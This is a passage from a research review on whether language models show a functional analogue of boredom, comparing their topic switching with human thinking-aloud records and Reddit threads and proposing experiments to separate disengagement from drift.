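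Some agents stayed varied, and Lai and colleagues looked at whether their users steered them differently. One user started his agent on food affordability and broadened its scope to finance when its replies became repetitive. Another supplied theology, an invented religion and slug biology. Frequent intervention didn't distinguish the more varied agents, since 69% of their users made changes at least weekly, as did 61% of the other agents' users.

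Among people who had changed their agent's set-up, 13 of the 33 with more varied agents had most recently altered the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 1 of the 17 with less varied agents. This survey category combines new information with changes to the model itself, so the result can't isolate the effect of new information.

The study also can't show that people's input caused the variety. Lai and colleagues selected interviewees partly by how novel their agents were, and the agents ran on different models that changed over time. Moltbook doesn't record whether people wrote or edited the posts. A user who values variety might have chosen a broader subject and a different model as well as better sources.

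A cleaner reference would use one model under fixed settings. In half the runs, the software could insert a paragraph from a random encyclopaedia article every 2,000 tokens. In the other half, it could insert a paragraph of the same length from another run by the same model. Both groups would have interruptions of the same length and frequency, but only the first would receive text from outside the model. The scores should cover only what the model writes, since the inserted paragraphs would raise the diversity of any transcript.

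### People thinking aloud

People also change topic when they have no task. Sripada and Taxali (2020), in *Structure in the stream of consciousness*, asked people to speak their thoughts aloud and found a "clump-and-jump" pattern, in which several related thoughts come before a jump to a new topic. Human raters agreed well on where the jumps were, and automated text analysis supported their judgements. Each new clump was only modestly related to the previous one, which looks more like abrupt switching than drift. This makes abrupt switches in a model's transcript less remarkable.

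In *The think aloud paradigm reveals differences in the content*, Raffaelli, Mills and colleagues (2021) recorded students who spent ten minutes alone in a plain room. The 27 students in the first analysis averaged 1,216 words and 28 thoughts. About two-thirds of the transitions between thoughts were "strong", meaning abrupt and with no obvious connection. The others were associative, like a remark that begins "speaking of Japanese". The averages in a second study were almost the same, at 1,285 words, 29 thoughts and 20 strong transitions.

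The first study's rate works out to about 17 strong transitions per 1,000 words, or two or three in a 200-token passage of roughly 150 words. Dividing these records into the passages recommended for model transcripts would therefore miss most of the switches.

For *Why do we think?*, Mildner and Tamir (2024) collected 3,359 shorter records of people speaking or typing their thoughts for two minutes. Software divided each record into thoughts and grouped them into topics. Records averaged 10.82 thoughts and 5.6 topics. The reported average was 3.04 thoughts per topic, but dividing 10.82 by 5.6 gives about 1.9, so the result depends on how the averaging is done.

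The records averaged about 135 words, which implies at least 34 switches per 1,000 words, twice the rate of strong transitions among the students. Different definitions of a topic could explain much of the difference. Human coders also agreed only moderately about jumps in Mildner and Tamir's data, with a kappa of 0.41, and agreement between the coders and the software was 0.30. There is therefore no single human switch rate to compare with a model's, so researchers would have to label human and model transcripts with the same coding guide.

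Mildner and Tamir also tested why people jump between topics. They drew on foraging, in which an animal leaves a patch when finding food there becomes too slow. Thoughts contained the most episodic detail, such as particulars of a remembered event, just after a jump and the least just before the next one. This is the human result closest to disengagement, since people left a topic as their thoughts about it became less detailed in this way.

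But words related to COVID-19, a common worry at the time, became more frequent before a jump. By that measure, people left topics when those topics were most relevant to their concerns. Whether a topic looks exhausted therefore depends on what the researcher assumes people want from it. Researchers have even less basis for making that assumption about a language model.

The fall in episodic detail was also tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations for a thought one standard deviation later in its topic. Detecting this fall took roughly 31,000 thoughts. The crossed design described earlier would produce about 18,000 passages, so it might miss an effect of this size.

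Think-aloud records have other limits as references:

- **Length:** At the students' pace, a person would need about five hours to produce 50,000 tokens. The records are comparable only with the beginning of a long run.
- **Outside input:** About 24% of the students' thoughts concerned their surroundings. A model writing alone has no room to look at.
- **Instructions:** Mildner and Tamir told people to try to talk continuously, so a pause or an early exit would have gone against the task.
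- **Setting:** Gilles and colleagues (2025) found thinking aloud as valid as interrupting people to ask about their thoughts, but thoughts in a laboratory may differ from those in daily life.

Human thought can also narrow for reasons other than boredom. Raffaelli and colleagues measured each thought's similarity to the next thought and its average similarity to all later ones. The more negative a thought was, the higher it scored on both measures, and this narrowing was stronger in people prone to brooding. These people seem to have stayed on a subject because it held their attention, not because they had exhausted it.

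### Models compared with Reddit threads

Kong and colleagues compared models with people over much longer texts. They chose six open discussion questions from Reddit and joined the comments under each in chronological order. They gave the same questions to groups of three agents from four model families. Each human or model discussion contributed exactly 20,000 tokens.

| Measure | Reddit threads | Models | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
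|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the first 200 tokens | 0.507 | 0.367 | 0.140 (0.109 to 0.160) |
| Vendi Score divided by number of passages | 0.562 | 0.249 | 0.313 (0.270 to 0.353) |

Each Vendi Score came from twenty passages of 100 tokens, so the threads contained the equivalent of about 11 distinct passages, and the models' discussions contained about 5. Between the early and late stretches, the threads became slightly more varied, while the discussions from all four model families became slightly less varied.

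Matching the topic and the number of tokens rules out two simple explanations for the gap. But a thread includes many people with different lives, and several may answer the question without building on anyone else's comment. By contrast, three copies of one model share the same weights, and each receives what the others write.

In a separate comparison, Kong and colleagues measured how far each message was from the first one in 2,000 Reddit threads and in the models' topic-free runs. At the second message, the average distance was already 0.690 for Reddit and 0.283 for the models. By the 92nd, the averages were 0.748 and 0.458. The gap had shrunk, so the models' lower variety can't be mainly a result of getting stuck as the conversation went on.

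Disengagement is also hard to see in threads, because someone who tires of the question can leave and a newcomer with something else to say may take over. A thread can stay lively even if every participant loses interest after one comment. Kong and colleagues also required at least 50 comments, which excludes discussions that ended early.

Kong and colleagues tried to adjust for the number of contributors. The difference in distance fell only from 0.140 to 0.126, but the Vendi difference fell from 0.313 to 0.225, with a wide interval from 0.134 to 0.465. When they used the raw number of contributors instead of its logarithm, the Vendi difference was 0.281. The model groups never had more than three contributors, so the adjustment depends on assumptions about how variety grows with group size, and they call it a sensitivity analysis, not a matched comparison.

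### A closer human match

Comparing single Reddit users with single Moltbook agents removes the effect of having many participants, and a large gap remains. But a Reddit user can choose which discussions to join and can bring in whatever happened that day, so the user is still not an equivalent baseline for a model that receives only its own text.

The closest human match for a model writing alone is one person writing alone, with the same opening and no outside material. For self-play it is two people in conversation, and for Kong and colleagues' groups, the same three people throughout. Researchers should compare equal amounts of text and give people and models the same option to stop.

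These human records would be more useful if they included boredom ratings. An hour of thinking aloud would produce roughly 10,000 tokens, and participants could rate their boredom every few minutes. Because the ratings would interrupt them, a second group should do the same session without ratings. Researchers could then check whether people's novelty scores fall, they change topics sooner or they give shorter replies as they become bored. If a measure doesn't change with boredom in people, there is little reason to treat it as a sign of a functional analogue of boredom in a model.

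## Experiments that separate disengagement from drift

Even a measure that tracks boredom in people can't show why a model leaves a topic. To find out, researchers have to change something that affects one process but not the others, then check whether the model's topic switches also change. The table lists the results expected under each process. Content yield is the amount of new material per passage, such as the number of facts that appear for the first time.

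| | Disengagement | Drift | Attractor state | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch hazard | Rises as the topic runs out | Flat if steps are random, rising if they keep one direction | High outside the region, low inside | Near zero once the loop starts |
| Content yield before a switch | Below the run's average | About average | No fixed pattern on the way in | Near zero, but no switch follows |
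| Richer topic | Stays longer | No change, unless the topic is also broader | Ends in the same region anyway | May start later |
| Available alternative | Leaves sooner if it offers more | No change in timing | Takes it up, then settles again | Ignores it |
| New input | Stays on the topic if the input adds to it | Drifts on from the input | Changes briefly, then returns | Breaks, then may restart |

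A rising hazard of switching topics isn't enough to identify disengagement, since simulated drift in one direction also produces one. Nor is a change after new input, since almost any run will show one. Responses to richer topics and to alternatives are more informative, because only disengagement makes the timing of a switch depend on what both the current topic and its alternatives offer.

A richer topic has to offer more to say without being broader, because a drifting run takes longer to leave a broad topic like "the sea" than a narrow one like "limpets", and so keeps its topic label longer.

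### When to leave a patch

In foraging theory, Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) gives a precise rule for when to leave a food source that yields less and less. A bird in a berry bush finds fewer berries per minute as it empties the bush, but flying to another bush takes time. The bird does best if it leaves when its current rate of finding food falls below its average rate over the whole trip, including flights.

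The same arithmetic works for topics. If G(n) is the number of new facts in n passages on a topic, and each switch costs c passages with nothing new in them, the long-run average is

R(n) = G(n) / (n + c).

The best time to leave a topic is after n passages, where n maximizes R(n). Suppose every topic yields 5 new facts in its first passage, 3 in its second, 2 in its third and 1 in its fourth.

| Passages before leaving | New facts in total | Average if a switch costs 1 passage | Average if a switch costs 3 passages |
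|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 8 | **2.67** | 1.60 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.50 | **1.67** |
| 4 | 11 | 2.20 | 1.57 |

When a switch takes one passage, it is best to leave after two, because a third would bring only 2 new facts, fewer than the average of 2.67. When a switch takes three passages, it is worth staying for the third. The rule therefore predicts that a model will stay longer on the same topic when switching takes more passages or when the other topics offer few new facts. A bird or a model can follow the rule approximately without doing the calculation.

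Hills and colleagues (2012) applied the rule to human memory, using a task in which people name as many animals as they can. People tend to name several related animals, such as sea animals, before moving to another category. According to *Predicting and Explaining Human Semantic Search in a Cognitive Model* (2017), the first animal in a new category took longer than average to produce, and the second took less. This fits the theorem, since people seem to leave a category when finding another member would take longer than their average.

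But a random walk can produce the same pattern. *Towards a Path Dependent Account of Category Fluency* (2024) notes that a 2015 model by Abbott and colleagues, a random walk through a network of related words, matches the theorem's predictions as well as the foraging model does. If sea animals are closely linked in the network, the walk keeps returning to ones it has already named, so new ones take longer to find. The model does not compare one category's yield with another's. The timing of switches in a language model's transcript would be ambiguous for the same reason.

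In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) studied the internal activity of five open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, during the animal-naming task. In four of them, the researchers used a technique called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words the model was disposed to write, based on activity in its intermediate layers. Among the 25 most active words, they counted the animals in the current category that the model hadn't yet named. As this count fell, the probability of a switch rose sharply. In three of the four models, the count predicted switches better than the total number of unnamed animals in the category did.

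This is good evidence that a model can switch topics as it runs out of things to say. But unlike in an unstructured run, the prompt asked for "as many different animals as you can", so a model that had run out of sea animals had to switch to another kind.

The supply may also fall because a switch is already under way. Leckie and colleagues found that words for the next category, such as "water", became more active before the model switched to it. Only 25 words count towards the supply, so the next category's words could push the remaining sea animals off the list. Leckie and colleagues also changed the switch rate by strengthening or weakening certain patterns of internal activity, but those patterns represented switching in general. A more direct test would suppress a few of the remaining sea animals and check whether the model leaves the category sooner.

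### Repetitive and varied histories

One way to test for disengagement is to give a model two histories that are equally long but contain different amounts of new material:

1. Have the model write ten different 200-token passages about tides. These form the varied history.
2. Have it paraphrase one of those passages until there are ten versions. These form the repetitive history.
3. Make a varied and a repetitive history about bees in the same way.
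4. Start each run with one of the four histories, add the same new passage about tides, and let the model continue without instructions.
5. Have annotators who haven't seen the histories mark whether the run leaves tides within five passages.

Suppose there are 100 runs for each history, with these invented results:

| History | About tides | About bees |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 20 runs leave tides | 20 runs leave tides |
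| Repetitive | 50 runs leave tides | 22 runs leave tides |

Context length can't explain these results, because all four histories contain 2,000 tokens. Time on topic can't explain the difference between 20 and 50 runs, because both groups had spent ten passages on tides. The repetitive bee history added only two runs, so repetition alone can't explain the difference either. The effect of repetition was 28 percentage points larger for tides than for bees (95% confidence interval about 11 to 45).

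The result is also evidence against copying and steady drift. A model that copied its context would have stayed on tides longer after the repetitive history. A model that drifted steadily across the subject would probably have left tides sooner after the varied history, which had already covered more of the subject.

A null result would be harder to interpret, because copying could cancel out disengagement. The topic also needs to be broad. Ten varied passages could cover nearly everything the model can produce about a narrow topic, so it might switch topics after the varied history as well.

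### Topics of different richness

Researchers can't easily tell how much a model has left to say about tides, but they can control how much it knows about a place that doesn't exist:

1. Write notes about two invented islands, with either 20 or 4 separate facts about each. This makes four versions of the notes.
2. Add material on an unrelated subject so that all four versions are equally long, and mention both islands by name equally often.
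3. Put the notes at the top of the context, begin a passage about the first island, and let the model continue.
4. Mark where each fact first appears, including any facts the model invents, and where the run leaves the first island.

Disengagement predicts that the model will stay longer on the first island when that island has 20 facts. But a model that simply worked through its notes would also stay longer, so the number of facts about the second island provides a better test. If the model follows the patch-leaving rule, it should leave the first island sooner when the second has 20 facts than when it has 4. Neither drift nor simply working through the notes predicts this difference.

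The yield just before a switch also helps test whether the model follows the rule. If it does, it should leave a rich island and a poor one at about the same yield, provided the island it moves to is equally rich in both cases. If it always leaves after six passages, the yield will be much higher when it leaves the rich island.

### A free option to change activity or stop

This experiment lets the model leave, and varies whether the topic still has something new to offer:

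1. After every fifth passage, insert a paragraph about the current topic. In half the runs it contains new information, and in the other half it paraphrases something already in the context.
2. Offer three options in random order: continue, change activity, or stop.
3. Carry out whatever the model chooses.
4. In a control group, replace the options with an irrelevant question, such as whether to number the next passage. This shows how much the interruption alone affects topic switching.

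If the model leaves more often after a paraphrase than after new information, its choice depends on how much new information it receives. Changing activity suggests boredom more strongly than deciding to stop does, because stopping fits apathy equally well.

In *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025), models could leave continuations of real conversations by calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a question about whether they wanted to leave. They left in 0.28% to 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. The question produced many false exits, and models' answers depended on which option came first.

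The transcripts contained replies by older OpenAI models, and Ensign and colleagues found that models left more often when another model had written the earlier replies. After correcting for this and for false exits, they estimated that the rate of leaving ranges from 0.06% to 7%. It is therefore better for the model being tested to write any history pasted into a run.

The situations in which models left include abuse, harmful requests, disgusting material, and being corrected after a mistake, so an exit alone doesn't show that a model was bored. Leaving is also distinct from refusal, since in up to 13% of the real conversations models left without refusing the request.

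Early exits can also come from confusion, which someone who counted only exits might mistake for boredom. In Wang and colleagues' free-time sessions, 20 models had up to ten turns with a terminal, web access and a tool for ending the session. Weaker models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3, often got confused by the tools and quit early. More capable models generally used more turns (r = 0.66) and covered more topics (r = 0.56).

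### What tedium aversion adds

When the same study had models choose between a shorter and a longer job, more capable models were more averse to tedium. Among models that don't reason before answering, the more capable ones were more likely to avoid the longer tedious jobs. Among those that always reason, the more capable ones were also more likely to choose the longer creative jobs, so a growing preference for short jobs can't explain the trend.

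Wang and colleagues put the options in random order, which keeps a bias towards the first option from looking like a preference for short jobs. In another of their experiments, Llama 3.3 70B showed such a bias, favouring whichever task came first by odds of about 257 to 1.

They argue that training doesn't easily explain tedium aversion, because developers want models to do tedious work. But the models may instead be avoiding errors. Sorting 160 words has one correct answer and many chances to make a mistake, while writing a set of metaphors has no single correct answer. A model trained to give correct answers might choose the shorter sorting job for that reason alone. A job that is tedious but nearly impossible to get wrong, such as copying short words, would help distinguish tedium aversion from error avoidance.

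To test for disengagement during a task, researchers could start a model on 160 temperature conversions and offer it a switch to metaphors once per run, after 20, 40 or 80 conversions. A model that simply prefers metaphors should accept equally often at all three points, while one that is disengaging from the conversions should accept more often after 80 than after 20. Because a longer context might make any offer more attractive, a second group of runs should get the same offers during a long creative task.

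### New subjects in a stalled run

Another approach is to interrupt a run that has stopped producing anything new. *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) tested this on three base models. Each run began with one sentence, such as a line about a baker counting loaves, and continued for 4,500 tokens. In nearly all conditions, the software prevented the model from ending the text. Without interruptions, the main model soon got stuck, and one run repeated "Highly recommended" for two thousand tokens.

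Ono Filho first added a repetition penalty, then every few hundred tokens inserted a phrase that opened a new subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". Claude Opus 5 rated how surprising short windows of text were, from 0 to 10. The scores below are averages over ten opening sentences, and every condition includes the repetition penalty.

| Inserted every 300 tokens | Earlier text kept | Earlier text removed |
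|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.60 | not tested |
| A paragraph break | 1.47 | 2.07 |
| "And so, as before," | 1.08 | not tested |
| A new subject | 2.90 | 3.75 |

The paragraph break alone had no detectable benefit, so interruption can't explain the higher scores. Another condition removed all the earlier text except the opening sentence and whatever the software had just inserted. New subjects worked at least as well in that condition, so their benefit didn't depend on the old subject still being in the model's context.

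A judge model assigned the scores, and some of its errors affected the results. In an early draft of the study, the rated windows could include the inserted sentences, so the judge credited the model with text that Ono Filho had written. In that draft, 300 tokens appeared to be the best interval between interruptions. When the windows contained only the model's own text, no interval from 150 to 900 tokens was clearly better than the others for surprise.

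Ono Filho also used the same four inserted sentences in rotation. When a sentence recurred, the model often repeated what it had written after that sentence the previous time. With interruptions every 150 to 300 tokens, 65–80% of the windows after an interruption were mostly word-for-word repeats. The judge received only the preceding 600 tokens, so it often couldn't recognise the repeats and rated old text as surprising.

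With the repeated windows excluded, surprise was still 1.2 to 1.4 points higher than with the repetition penalty alone. The judge also rated how well each window connected separate parts of the earlier text. With an interruption every 150 tokens, excluding the repeats reduced the gain on that scale from 2.37 points to 0.71, so most of that gain came from copying.

A replication with ten new opening sentences gave weaker support. Excluding repeats, the gain in surprise was 0.82 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 1.44). The advantage over a paragraph break was 0.52 points, which could be due to chance. New subjects probably make the next passage more surprising, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

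When the judge read complete runs with the inserted sentences removed, runs given a new subject every 150 tokens scored 0.10 for surprise, compared with 1.40 for runs with only the penalty. The interrupted runs kept restarting and repeating themselves. These results are a reason, when using a model as a judge, to score only the text that the studied model wrote, search the whole run for copies, and have some runs rated from beginning to end.

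### Why recovery doesn't show disengagement

Recovery after an inserted sentence shows that these runs could still change, but it doesn't show why they had stalled. It is therefore not enough evidence to call them bored. The inserted sentence changes which words are likely to come next, whatever caused the stall. After "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," a story is a likely continuation, even for a model that was repeating itself a moment earlier. An attractor state can also give way briefly to a new subject.

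Most of the interruptions came at fixed intervals, so they couldn't show whether the model would have left a subject because the subject was exhausted. Ono Filho also tried a monitor that timed interruptions by the run's own activity, such as a sudden jump in meaning or a return to old material. At the same average frequency, surprise was almost identical after the two kinds of interruption, at 3.09 for the monitor's and 3.08 for the regular ones.

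In another condition, the model could end its document and start a new one whenever that became the likely continuation. The text was more coherent but no more surprising than with the penalty alone. If the model had ended documents to find something new, its text should have been more surprising.

A better test would insert new information about the current topic at random moments in some runs, and a paraphrase of equal length in others. If the model disengages from exhausted topics, the new information should keep it on the topic for more additional time when the topic's yield has already fallen than when there is still plenty left to say. Unlike a simple before-and-after comparison of surprise, this test accounts for the state of the run before the insertion.

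### Asking the model how interested it is

*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) tested whether models' ratings of their own states match measurements of their internal activity. Martorell trained probes, simple detectors that place a model's activity on a scale such as bored to interested. At each turn of 40 short conversations, Martorell used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model for a rating from 0 to 9. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the ratings correlated with the probe measurements on four such scales, at 0.40 to 0.76. Strengthening the probed activity also changed the ratings in the expected direction.

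The revised version of the study, *Don't Ask*, covers more models and has less encouraging results. It finds that asking the question changes the activity the probes measure. The ratings mostly matched the model's state after the question and were a poor guide to its state before the question, which is what researchers need to measure to study boredom.

The ratings weren't specific either. In six of seven Llama and Gemma models, the average rating was less closely related to its own probe than to the best-matching of the other three. This is a strict test, because the best of three noisy matches will often beat a single one by chance. But models' self-ratings were also related nearly as closely to their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as to their ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44). A low rating for interest may therefore describe a dull conversation more than the model itself.

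Other evidence links self-reports to behaviour. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. Repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, tended to get low ratings. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and then had to do the one they chose. When a model was offered the same pair twice and chose the same task both times, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

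Ratings before a task also correlated with the effort that a model judge perceived in the result (r = 0.31) and, more weakly, with the result's length (r = 0.18). Differences between tasks could produce these correlations. For example, no model can finish counting to a billion, so that task might get both a low rating and a poor result without the low rating causing the poor result.

Nahum and colleagues also kept the task the same and changed its introduction. When they told models that a task was futile or meaningless, the models reported less motivation and wrote shorter, worse answers. But the futility prompt included the words "no point in trying hard", so the models may have written shorter answers because they were following the prompt.

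Researchers could copy an unstructured run partway through, ask for an interest rating in the copy, and then delete the copy. The original would continue without the question in its context. The ratings would add useful information only if low ratings predicted earlier topic switches, even among runs with the same yield and time on topic.

### Could models be copying human boredom?

The main objection to all of these tests is that models learn from human writing, in which people complain of boredom and change the subject when they have nothing to add. A model could reproduce both habits without anything in it that works like boredom.

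A model might have learned from people only where texts usually move on, such as after five paragraphs about tides, or it might have learned to respond to how much is left to say in the text at hand. The second would still count as disengagement in the functional sense, because the definition concerns what makes the model leave. The objection is therefore strongest against evidence that a fixed habit could produce.

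The model can't have learned from human text how long to write about a newly invented island. If it stays longer when the island has more facts, and leaves sooner when the other island has more to write about, a learned typical length can't explain the difference. The result would be stronger if it appeared in several genres, since writers drop subjects more often in diaries than in encyclopaedia articles.

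A more demanding test would control a small model's training data. Researchers could train one copy on ordinary text and another on text in which every topic ends at a random point, often mid-explanation. If only the first copy left topics when their yield fell, it probably learned the behaviour from how people end topics. If both did, something other than copied endings would have to be the cause. Removing only sentences about boredom would be a much weaker test, because the remaining text would still show writers moving on when they had finished.

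Several seemingly relevant results wouldn't settle the question. A model that writes "I'm bored" could be repeating a common phrase. A probe trained on the instructed "bored assistant" responses in *Don't Ask* might detect only a bored style of writing. Tedium aversion that grows with capability is weak evidence, because more capable models are also better at imitating people. A comparison between a base model and an assistant would show only whether assistant training matters, since both have learned from human text.

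Strengthening a boredom representation mid-run, as suggested earlier, would be more informative. If the model then mentioned boredom more often but did not leave exhausted topics any sooner, the representation probably has little effect on when the model switches topics.
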